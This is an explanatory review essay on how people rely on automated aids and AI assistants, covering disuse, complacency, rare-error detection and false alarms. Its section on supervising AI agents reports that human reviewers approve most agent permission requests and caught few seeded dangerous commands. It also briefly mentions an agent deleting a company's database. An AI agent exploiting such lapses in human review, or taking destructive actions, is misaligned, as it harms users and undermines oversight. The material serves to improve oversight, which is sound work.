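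### People gain too little from a very good aid

Signal detection experiments allow a stricter test, because researchers can calculate how well a person and an aid could do together. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments with 113 people in total. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. This was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. In some blocks of trials, an aid gave its answer before the image appeared. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and participants found out after every trial whether their own answer was correct.

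If the person and the aid make independent judgements, the best possible combination gives more weight to whichever is more sensitive. Its sensitivity is:

best d′ = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

Participants working alone had a sensitivity (d′) of about 2, and the aid had a d′ of 3. The best combination of the two would have reached about 3.6. The aid raised participants' d′ by only about 0.5, and they fell about 1.0 short of the best combination in all three experiments. They were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. The aid alone was right 93% of the time, so they would have done better on average by copying its answer every time. The best combination would have been right about 96% of the time.

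To reach 96%, participants would have had to use the aid's estimates of how strong its evidence was. In the first and third experiments the aid supplied these estimates as numbers, but people made little use of them. They gained just as much in the second experiment, where the aid gave only its answer. They also fell well short of the lower accuracy they could have achieved from the answers alone. The third experiment awarded five points for each correct answer and took away five for each wrong one, but this made little difference.

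Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with the predictions of several possible strategies. Probability matching came closest to predicting people's overall sensitivity. Under this strategy, a person who disagrees with an aid that is right 93% of the time accepts its answer in 93% of disagreements, regardless of who is right. But people's answers shifted towards the aid's much less than this strategy predicts, so they probably weren't following it. Based on the average figures, someone who accepted the aid's answer in about two-thirds of disagreements, chosen at random, would also have been right 90% of the time.

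This is fairly strong evidence of disuse, as participants knew how reliable the aid was and had feedback throughout. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* also found that people used an equally sensitive aid inefficiently. The main reservation is that participants had little at stake, since they received the same $10 however well they did, and some may have preferred to judge the dots for themselves. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the poor use of an aid in a more realistic, though still simulated, task.

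The same researchers then varied the aid's reliability in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021). Participants worked with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved their performance and the 60% aid did not. Yet participants used the 60% aid close to optimally and the better aids very inefficiently.

If a person with a d′ of 2 combines their judgment with a 60%-accurate aid in the best possible way, their d′ rises only to 2.06, so they lose almost nothing by ignoring the aid. With a 96%-accurate aid, their d′ could rise to about 4, and ignoring the aid leaves them at 2. A habit of giving aids too little weight is therefore nearly harmless with a poor aid and becomes more wasteful as aids improve.

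### What people will pay to use a generative tool

People now give AI much more open-ended work than sorting dots. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested 577 US adults with a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, each from a prompt attributed to another person. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them. To keep participants' attention, they paid $0.10 for each correct guess about whether the tool would succeed. Participants then saw a summary of the results, including the percentage of errors.

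In the second part, participants saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to produce each one with the tool. Each success earned them $0.50. For every diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This procedure gives participants no reason to bid more or less than they think the chance is worth. Someone who expects to succeed 60% of the time and cares only about the average payoff should bid $0.30.

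| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected value at the success rate seen | Bid as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | 60% |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | 69% |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | 84% |

People bid less after seeing more errors, and both steps down were statistically significant. But between the lowest and highest error rates, the expected value fell by 20 cents and the average bid by only 6. On these figures people undervalued the tool at every error rate, and undervalued the best version most. (It made little difference whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams, a result that bears on the later question of which errors matter.)

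The comparison is rough, mainly because participants had to write their own prompts, and they couldn't know from the tool's success rate with someone else's prompts how often it would succeed with theirs. They may also have disliked gambling, or wanted some reward for the effort of writing. Bids also had to be below $0.50, so careless bidders with a true value of $0.45 could underbid by much more than they could overbid.

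People may have bid too little because they doubted their own prompts, but that does not so easily explain why their bids changed so little. If participants had expected their prompts to work 60% as often as those in the demonstration, they would have bid $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15. The actual bids fell only half as much. Random bidding could explain some of this smaller fall, since it pulls every group's average towards the middle of the permitted range.

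People may also have been sensibly reluctant to conclude much from ten attempts. Someone who already believed that attempts would succeed about 39% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen 23 earlier ones, would bid almost exactly the amounts in the table. Anthis and colleagues didn't measure beliefs in a way that could rule this out. The experiment shows that seeing errors reduces use, but it provides weaker evidence than the dot experiments do that people use a good tool too little.

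### Why people misjudge how much to rely on an aid

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, propose that over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case. Suppose a system flags a possible problem. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the problem is really there is:

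(recall × base rate) / [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Recall is the share of real problems that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of problem-free cases that it flags. In the earlier mammogram example, recall was 80%, the false-positive rate was 10% and the base rate was 1%, so a woman whose mammogram raised an alarm had about a 7% chance of cancer. Someone who mistook recall for that chance would put it at 80%, and someone who assumed a base rate of 50% would put it at 89%. Either mistake would lead them to trust the alarm far too much.

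Mikhaylova and colleagues proposed this on theoretical grounds and did not test it in an experiment. The same kind of neglect could also lead to disuse, if people ignore how rarely an assistant errs. Suppose 60% of an assistant's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones look wrong to the overseer. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, 60% of the outputs that look wrong are wrong, and overruling them makes sense. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, that figure falls to 24%. An overseer who kept overruling everything that looked wrong would then overrule about three right answers for every wrong one.

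A second proposed cause is probability matching, which means following an aid about as often as it is right. Suppose a person answering yes-or-no questions has nothing to go on except an aid that is right 80% of the time. Following it every time gives 80% accuracy. Following it on a random 80% of occasions, and giving the opposite answer on the rest, gives (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2), or 68%. Yet Mikhaylova and colleagues describe it as widely accepted that people should rely on an 80% accurate system in around 80% of cases. That is good advice only if people have some way of telling when the system is wrong.

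People don't always match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. Schuler describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in which participants responded to alarms in a simulated chemical plant. When they had no way to check, most of them either followed at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%. Participants ignored that many only when half or fewer of the alarms were true. This is much closer than matching to the all-or-nothing behaviour that is mathematically best. In an earlier experiment by Bliss and colleagues (1995), however, just under 10% of participants responded in such an extreme way. Researchers still disagree about whether matching is a limitation of human reasoning or a sophisticated response to uncertainty.

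Slow learning is another likely cause. Schuler reviews two studies by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified vessels with an aid. In the 2023 study, participants at first used the aid too little and were slow to change. In the 2022 study, use rose slowly when a poor aid got better and fell more sharply when a good one got worse. If that pattern is general, people will underuse an assistant for some time after it improves from a bad start.

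Learning is harder still without feedback, as in the second part of the diagram experiment, where participants found out only at the end how well their prompts had done. It is also hard when errors are rare. In the invoice example, the right policy depends on whether the error rate is 1% or 2%. An overseer who thoroughly checked 100 invoices would find no errors 37% of the time at the lower rate and 13% of the time at the higher one, so a clean batch of 100 would not show which rate is correct. An overseer who checks no invoices learns nothing about the rate. But a lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because the participants in the dot experiments knew the aid's reliability, had feedback on every trial, and still used the aid too little.

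People may also react strongly to seeing an error, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called algorithm aversion. Anthis and colleagues write that people stop using simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and judge them more harshly than they would a human adviser. The diagram experiment isn't a clean test of this, because every participant saw at least one error and there was no human adviser for comparison. But participants don't seem to have abandoned the tool, since those who had seen it fail half the time bid only 22% less than those who had seen it fail once.

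Other research has found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024, revised 2026), Fu and Hanaki conclude from earlier studies that aversion depends on how people see the algorithm and the task, rather than being a fixed bias. For example, aversion is stronger in tasks that seem subjective.

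In Fu and Hanaki's experiment, students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, then received an estimate from ChatGPT or from other students and could revise their answer. They relied more on ChatGPT than on other students, and its advice was also better. The experiment compared sources of advice and did not set the error rate, so the results don't show how reliance responds to accuracy alone. Students' accuracy improved mainly when the advice was good and they used it. When the advice was far from a student's first estimate, the student was more likely to take it into account but moved a smaller part of the way towards it, and a single average of reliance would hide these opposite effects.

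### How one person can show both misuse and disuse

A person whose reliance changes too little with the error rate will over-rely on a poor assistant and under-rely on a good one. Suppose an overseer uses an assistant for two jobs, with the same costs as in the invoice example, and checks half of the items in each. The assistant is wrong on 1% of items in the first job and 20% in the second. For every 1,000 items in the first job, the overseer spends $2,500 on checks that prevent $1,500 of losses. For every 1,000 items in the second, the overseer saves $2,500 by leaving half unchecked, but incurs $30,000 of losses that checking them would have prevented.

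In the diagram experiment, average bids were too low for a tool that succeeded 90% of the time and close to the right amount for one that succeeded 50% of the time. If that linear trend continued beyond the error rates that Anthis and colleagues tested, people would bid too much for any tool that succeeded less than about 39% of the time. According to Fu and Hanaki, a separate study by Tse and colleagues (2024) found that giving people more freedom over the final decision could lead them to over-rely on an algorithm even when it performed badly.

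An overseer can also over-rely and under-rely on the same assistant in a single job, by accepting answers that are fluent but wrong and rejecting ones that are correct but surprising. Telling this person to trust the assistant more would reduce the under-reliance but increase the over-reliance, and telling them to trust it less would do the reverse. To reduce both, they would have to get better at recognising which answers are wrong.

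## Do people stop catching errors when errors become rare?

Experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare or unexpected. Overseers have to pay attention to catch a wrong answer, and a long run of right answers gives them little reason to do so. But a more accurate assistant also makes fewer errors, so it could still reduce the total harm.

### The complacency experiments

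*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed low or high for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

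After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using one whose reliability changed. But when watching for failures was their only task, people detected them very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed.

This doesn't prove that people stop watching a reliable machine, because the main comparison was between steady and changing reliability, not between rare and common errors. Some participants in the steady condition worked with a consistently poor routine, so they had plenty of failures to notice. People may settle into a fixed way of dividing their attention when reliability is steady, while changes in reliability keep giving them reasons to look again.

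Later work by Parasuraman, Molloy and others (1996) found that people detected a smaller share of automation failures as the automation became more reliable, according to *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection. In another of their studies, people caught 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves, but less than 40% when they supervised automation that did the monitoring. Pilots supervising the automation caught less than 60%.

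Early studies disagreed about whether people miss more failures when they supervise a system than when they control it. Gawron describes a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft. They missed some failures in the part of the flight control they were handling themselves, but none in the part the autopilot was handling. Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found the opposite with a simpler task, following a moving target on a screen. Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people notice failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use them, and that otherwise it only adds to their workload. Gawron finds this plausible because landing an aircraft takes much more attention than following a target.

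### The first failure

Many users of a very reliable system never see it fail. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens gives the example of a failure that has a frequency of 0.1% across all users but that a typical user never encounters. That user experiences an error rate of zero, and a failure would be a complete surprise.

Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the unpredictable*, pooled 26 papers on pilots, mostly in simulators, to estimate how much more often they miss events that surprise them. Each pilot faced an unannounced but clearly detectable event, such as a warning light, an aircraft on the runway or a mistaken instruction from air traffic control. Pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones.

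The whole difference came from events outside the window, where the share that pilots missed fell from 50% to 23%. Pilots missed 41% of events inside the cockpit both times. Hooey and colleagues suggest that real flying has already taught pilots to expect trouble with their instruments, so the first such event in a simulator doesn't truly surprise them. Many of these events were unrelated to an automated aid, so the figures measure the effect of surprise in general.

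In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested how people respond the first time an aid that gives advice fails. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process-control system. The aid was right for several trials, which made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Then, without warning, it gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

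Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose aid disappeared took longer but were only modestly less accurate. This is probably because people who get no advice know they have to work out the answer themselves, whereas wrong advice looks just like the correct advice that came before it. Most errors by AI assistants that write text or code are wrong answers rather than missing ones.

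Experience in the field doesn't seem to prevent people from missing rare errors. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a study of 48 people with air traffic control experience who used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft into conflict with another. Participants resolved fewer conflicts on this first failure than when the aid was right.

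People missed errors partly because they had stopped checking, but that isn't the full explanation. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Most had an aid that diagnosed faults. The readings needed to verify a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, so the researchers could see what each person had checked.

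Up to half of the participants with an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis. Of these 18, seven had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. Participants who caught the error had spent longer on each reading when the numbers didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

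This is a problem for organisations that try to verify oversight from activity logs. A log can record that an overseer opened each document, but not whether they compared it with the assistant's answer. The time they spent is a little more informative, though people can read slowly without reading carefully.

### Why people miss rare errors

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms with different predictions. If people miss errors because they are attending to other tasks, removing those tasks should restore detection. The 1993 experiments support this, since people with nothing else to do detected failures very efficiently.

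Fading vigilance alone can't explain the 1993 result, because it should make detection worse over time even when people have only one task. The difference in detection took about 20 minutes to appear, but it didn't appear among people who were only monitoring. The sessions lasted only half an hour, however, and detection might decline over a full working day even without competing tasks.

A third mechanism is the low-prevalence effect, found in research on visual search tasks such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the effect also applies to checking an assistant's work, overseers would miss a larger share of errors as errors became rarer, even if they were rested and had no other task.

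Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes two changes thought to produce the low-prevalence effect. People become less ready to report a target, and they give up sooner on images that contain none. In signal detection terms, the criterion c rises, so false alarms fall along with hits. This pattern could come from a habit of answering "nothing there" after a quick look, but it doesn't fit a general loss of the ability to see targets.

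In a study of breast-cancer screening, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how experts judged the same cancers in two settings. The experts missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set of images where it was common, according to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Because the cancers were the same, their difficulty can't explain the gap, although the settings may have differed in other ways. One of the researchers suggests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that roughly half of the cancers missed in screening may be missed because cancer is rare. According to the same article, the researchers chose the cases for the study, so the miss rates don't measure the hospital's overall performance.

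*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments with about 40 adults each. The researchers asked participants to pick the item most similar to a target on every trial, instead of asking whether a target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect without any training. Participants had to pick something every time, so they couldn't stop early and answer "nothing there", which suggests that the option to do so causes much of the problem.

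Some kinds of error can also be much rarer than errors overall. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* gives the cancer rate in mammography as about 0.5%, but one specific sign of possible cancer appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. In millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security, players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. An assistant with a 1% error rate may likewise make many kinds of mistake, some of which an overseer may almost never have seen.

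These mechanisms can operate together, so a busy overseer may look at the output less often, look more briefly, and fail to take in what they see. Checking less may also be partly sensible, for the reasons given in the invoice example. The visual search results are only indirect evidence about AI assistants, because participants were searching images rather than judging answers that something else had produced.

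### Automation that does more of the work

Wickens's title refers to a comparison of automation to a tree, which falls harder the higher it stands. The evidence for this comes largely from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and others, which combined 18 experiments on the degree of automation. The degree of automation increases from an aid that only diagnoses a fault, to one that also recommends a repair, to one that carries out the repair.

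People performed better with more automation when it worked and worse when it broke down. The degree of automation had an average rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown, though the second figure comes from only nine experiments. The trade-off was stronger in six experiments that compared aids that only analysed information with aids that also helped choose an action.

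This meta-analysis is often relevant to the design of AI assistants, but it doesn't directly answer whether rare errors are harder to catch, because the experiments varied how much of the work the automation did, not how often it erred. "Failure" meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand, so the −0.34 doesn't measure whether they would notice a wrong answer. The researchers also ranked results by statistical significance, which has the same weakness as Wickens and Dixon's scoring of imperfect aids.

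### People supervising AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as running commands on a computer, and often rely on people to catch their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

Some agents ask the user's permission before each action. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't show over-reliance, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas few people have a preference about a routine command.

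Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

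The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands caught is consistent with people paying less attention after a long run of harmless requests. Yet testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, so most of the failure can't be due to what happened during the session. They may have already had the habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have understood the commands. The two rates also come from different testers, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

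The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a normal user. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

Reviewers may lack information as well as attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both. A request to run a setup script, for example, may look routine whatever the script contains, so even an attentive user can't judge the request without opening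 the script. Because the paper examined only reports of problems, it doesn't show how often approving without review leads to harm.

In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and practical factors such as time and fatigue. Several mechanisms from the older research therefore seem to apply to this work too.

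*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some evidence on how long a failure keeps people alert. Participants worked with an agent whose output sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning an error with no visible warning. They resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, seeded errors might have to be frequent to keep overseers alert.

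Participants often remained highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome of the previous round didn't correct this. An overseer's confidence therefore seems a poor guide to whether their checking works. Those who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task, as in the life-support experiment.

### Can a better assistant do more harm?

As in the earlier formula for wrong decisions, the share of outputs with an uncaught error is the error rate (e) multiplied by the share of errors that the overseer misses (m). Suppose an older assistant is wrong 20% of the time and its overseer misses 30% of the errors. The product is 6%, or 60 uncaught errors in 1,000 outputs. The table compares this with some better assistants. (It leaves out right answers that the overseer wrongly changes.)

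| Error rate | Share of errors missed | Uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 60 |
| 10% | 50% | 50 |
| 10% | 80% | 80 |
| 2% | 80% | 16 |
| 2% | 100% | 20 |

With the 2% assistant, the overseer catches only a fifth of the errors, but the number of uncaught errors falls by almost three-quarters. Since m can't exceed 100%, any assistant with an error rate below 6% leaves fewer uncaught errors than the older system, even if nobody checks its work. An assistant with an error rate between 6% and 20% can leave more if its overseer becomes careless enough, as in the third row.

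In general, the number of uncaught errors rises only if m grows by a larger factor than e shrinks. The next table shows how much the share missed grew in four of the comparisons above.

| Comparison | Lower share missed | Higher share missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots: later unexpected events, then first ones | 29% | 48% | 1.7 |
| Mammography experts: cancer common, then rare | 12% | 30% | 2.5 |
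| Agent users: right after a visible failure, then one task later | 50% | 91% | 1.8 |
| Coding testers: early requests, then after 50 or more | 83% | 95% | 1.1 |

If switching to an assistant with a third of the errors made people worse at catching them by no more than these studies found, fewer errors would still get past them. This is only a rough guide, because only one of the four studies, the mammography study, compared common targets with rare ones.

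The result is less reassuring where checking was already excellent. If the overseer of the older assistant had missed only 5% of its errors, 1% of outputs would have contained an uncaught error. If the overseer then switched to the 2% assistant and missed 80% of its errors, that figure would rise to 1.6%. A better assistant is therefore most likely to do harm where checks are already very careful, especially if managers relax them because the assistant is accurate.

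Higher volume can also reverse the gain. If the assistant with the 2% error rate produces ten times as much work, its 10,000 outputs contain 160 uncaught errors, compared with 60 in the original 1,000. Uncaught errors return to 60 when volume reaches 3.75 times the original. Anthropic reports that teams using its automated approval mode submit about 25% more code changes, which is far below that level. Whether more errors in total means more harm depends on what the extra work replaces. If people had previously done the other 9,000 items by hand and left errors in 5% of them, those items alone would have contained 450 errors.

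Volume can also increase within a single task. If an agent has a 1.6% chance of making an uncaught error at each step, and errors are independent, a ten-step task has about a 15% chance of containing at least one. A person who used the older assistant for one step at a time would have faced a 6% chance of an uncaught error per task. Long tasks given to a better agent can therefore be less reliable than short tasks given to a worse one, even though each step is more reliable.

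The remaining errors may also cost more. At $500 each, as in the invoice example, 60 uncaught errors cost $30,000 and 16 cost $8,000. But the better assistant's 16 errors would cost more in total if they averaged more than $1,875 each. This could happen if people trust it with more important work or let it take actions that they can't undo. An agent deleting a company's database does much more damage than a chatbot suggesting a wrong command that nobody runs.

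Loss of skill is different because it does most of its harm when the assistant is unavailable. While the assistant is working, an overseer who can no longer spot its errors can at worst miss all of them, which for the 2% assistant means 20 in 1,000 items. If the assistant is unavailable for 50 of those items, the person has to do them by hand. Someone who has kept their skills might get 5 of the 50 wrong (10%), while someone who has lost them might get 20 wrong (40%). Including the assistant's uncaught errors, the total would then be about 35 instead of about 20. It would pass the older system's 60 only if the assistant were unavailable for about 115 of the 1,000 items.

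Manzey and colleagues found some evidence of such a loss when participants went back to working without an aid. Participants whose aid had carried out repairs for them did not improve at stabilising the system by hand, while the other groups did. They had not become worse at diagnosing faults, even though the aid had been giving them diagnoses. The experiment was short, so it doesn't show what happens to someone who relies on an assistant for years.

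## Do false alarms and missed problems affect people differently?

Two aids that make the same number of errors can be very different to work with. An aid's errors tend to be mostly false alarms if it sounds an alarm at any faint sign of trouble, and mostly misses if it stays silent until the evidence is strong. In experiments, false alarms have tended to do wider damage than misses, but that damage is harder to find in real workplaces.

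### Trading misses for false alarms

A smoke alarm sounds when the amount of smoke passes a threshold. Burnt toast can give off more smoke than the start of a real fire, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. A lower threshold catches more fires but also makes the alarm sound more often for toast. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) notes that designers give smoke alarms a low threshold, and that people come to see them as unreliable.

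The table shows how a hypothetical aid with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 would perform at two thresholds on 1,000 cases, half of which are real problems.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 467 | 346 |
| Misses | 33 | 154 |
| False alarms | 154 | 33 |
| Correct rejections | 346 | 467 |
| Reliability | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 75% | 91% |
| Share of silences that are correct | 91% | 75% |

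The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a miss does M units of harm, a false alarm does F, and the evidence gives a probability p that the problem is real. Sounding the alarm is worthwhile when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If missing a weapon in a suitcase is 99 times as bad as searching a harmless suitcase, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of a weapon is above 1%. Most alarms may then be false even though the threshold is well chosen. But this assumes people search every suitcase that sets off the alarm. If false alarms lead them to stop searching, the low threshold loses its benefit.

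An aid can also decline to judge unclear cases. Swanson compared four aids, all with a sensitivity of 2, in a visual search task presented as a medical decision. One gave a yes-or-no answer every time and was right 84% of the time. The other three could also answer "uncertain". When they gave a yes-or-no answer, they were right 90%, 94% and 96% of the time, and the most accurate aid gave the fewest such answers. All four aids improved people's detection, and the three that could answer "uncertain" tended to help more. Earlier studies reviewed by Swanson had mixed results on whether such graded aids work better than yes-or-no ones.

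### Compliance and reliance on silence

People can depend on an aid through compliance, which means acting when it raises an alarm, and through reliance on silence, which means not checking because it has raised none. Either can be excessive or insufficient. Acting on a false alarm, or trusting the aid's silence when it has missed a problem, is misuse. Ignoring a true alarm is disuse, and so is continuing to check when the aid's silence is almost always correct.

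In papers from 2001 and 2004, Meyer proposed that false alarms make people comply less with alarms, and misses make them rely less on silence. After many false alarms, people respond to alarms slowly or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. After many misses, people keep checking the underlying information themselves, which leaves them less attention for other work. Schuler's pooled results fit this theory, since people accepted more alarms and more silences as each became more accurate.

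If the two effects were fully separate, false alarms would not change how much people rely on the assistant's silence. People might even be expected to rely on it more, because the table shows that lowering the threshold makes silence correct 91% of the time instead of 75%.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the theory on 32 students who did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to stop a ball from drifting off target. They also watched a gauge, which the researchers had made hard to read, and pressed a key if its value left a safe range. Each student completed 80 half-minute trials, and the gauge left the safe range in half of them.

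One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of trials. Each of these aids made 32 errors, which were all false alarms for one and all misses for the other. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their response was correct.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
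|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreed with true alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with correct silences | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with the aid's errors | – | – | 35% | 5% |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid. They still agreed with 93% of true alarms, so they seem to have checked the gauge before responding rather than ignored the alarm. Misses didn't reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid.

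Misses did make students rely less on the aid's silence. Those with the miss-prone aid reported a failure on 18% of the trials where it correctly stayed silent. They also controlled the joystick less well before any alarm or failure, with an average error of 182, compared with 98 to 131 for the groups with a perfect aid or no aid.

False alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence, contrary to the theory. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet their joystick error before any alarm or failure averaged 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group, though this difference could be due to chance. On trials with no failure or alarm, students with the false-alarm-prone aid did significantly worse than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they were watching the gauge.

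Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until later, if ever. False alarms may therefore lower people's trust in the aid as a whole. Frequent alarms may also distract people. Students may also have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm more quickly. That would have been sensible with an aid that sounded on 90% of trials and was wrong on 44% of those. The researchers point out that these students responded more slowly, but the students might have been slower still without looking ahead.

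Although the two aids had the same error rate, false alarms led to more mistakes. The agreement rates in the table imply that students gave a wrong final response on about 18% of trials with the false-alarm-prone aid and about 11% with the miss-prone one. The experiment's design may explain part of this gap. After a miss, the gauge stayed outside the safe range for at least 18 seconds, which gave students time to notice, but a student who responded too quickly to a false alarm could not take the response back. The groups were also small, with seven or eight students each, and false alarms occurred on 80% of the trials without a failure.

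Students with either of the unreliable aids did worse, on average, than those with no aid. This is unsurprising, because a d′ of 3.03 means that students working alone were right about 93% of the time, far more often than the aids. But in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) report that an aid with the same reliability of 0.6 helped people find military targets in a drone simulator. The targets were very hard to find, and the crossover formula predicts that a poor aid can help people whose unaided accuracy is low. However, people performed worse when they gave more attention to an aid prone to false alarms.

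Earlier drone experiments also suggested that false alarms affect both how people respond to alarms and how much they rely on the system when it is silent, but the evidence was weak because each participant saw only a few errors. In one experiment, eye tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew people's gaze to the system gauges and away from their other tasks. The type of error doesn't always matter, since Vicente and Matute found that it had no effect in their work.

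### Why most of an accurate aid's alarms can be false

In the gauge experiment, half of the trials contained a real failure. Real problems are usually much rarer, so most alarms can be false, as in the mammogram example. Suppose an aid detects 90% of real problems and raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases without a problem. The table shows how the results for 10,000 cases change with the base rate.

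| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% | 93.5% |

The aid works the same way in every row, and is slightly more reliable in the first row than in the last. At a base rate of 1%, there is a 43% chance that an overseer's first five alarms will all be false. Most of the aid's reliability comes from correctly staying silent, which the overseer has no reason to notice. An overseer who judges the aid by its alarms could easily conclude that it is useless.

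Acting on that conclusion would lose money. Suppose the aid looks for errors in the invoices from the earlier example, where each check costs $5. An alarm raises the chance of an error from 1% to 15%, so checking a flagged invoice prevents about $46 of losses on average. Checking an unflagged invoice prevents only about 32 cents. The firm should therefore check every flagged invoice and no others, even though 85% of the alarms are false.

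The designer could make the alarms more believable by raising the threshold. If 1% of cases have problems, an aid that is equally good at telling problems from normal cases would detect about 68% of problems, instead of 90%, when the threshold is high enough that half its alarms are true. In 10,000 cases, it would miss about 32 problems instead of 10. People would still catch more problems overall with the higher threshold if they ignored none of its true alarms but would have ignored more than about a quarter of them at the lower one.

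### Do people ignore alarms in practice?

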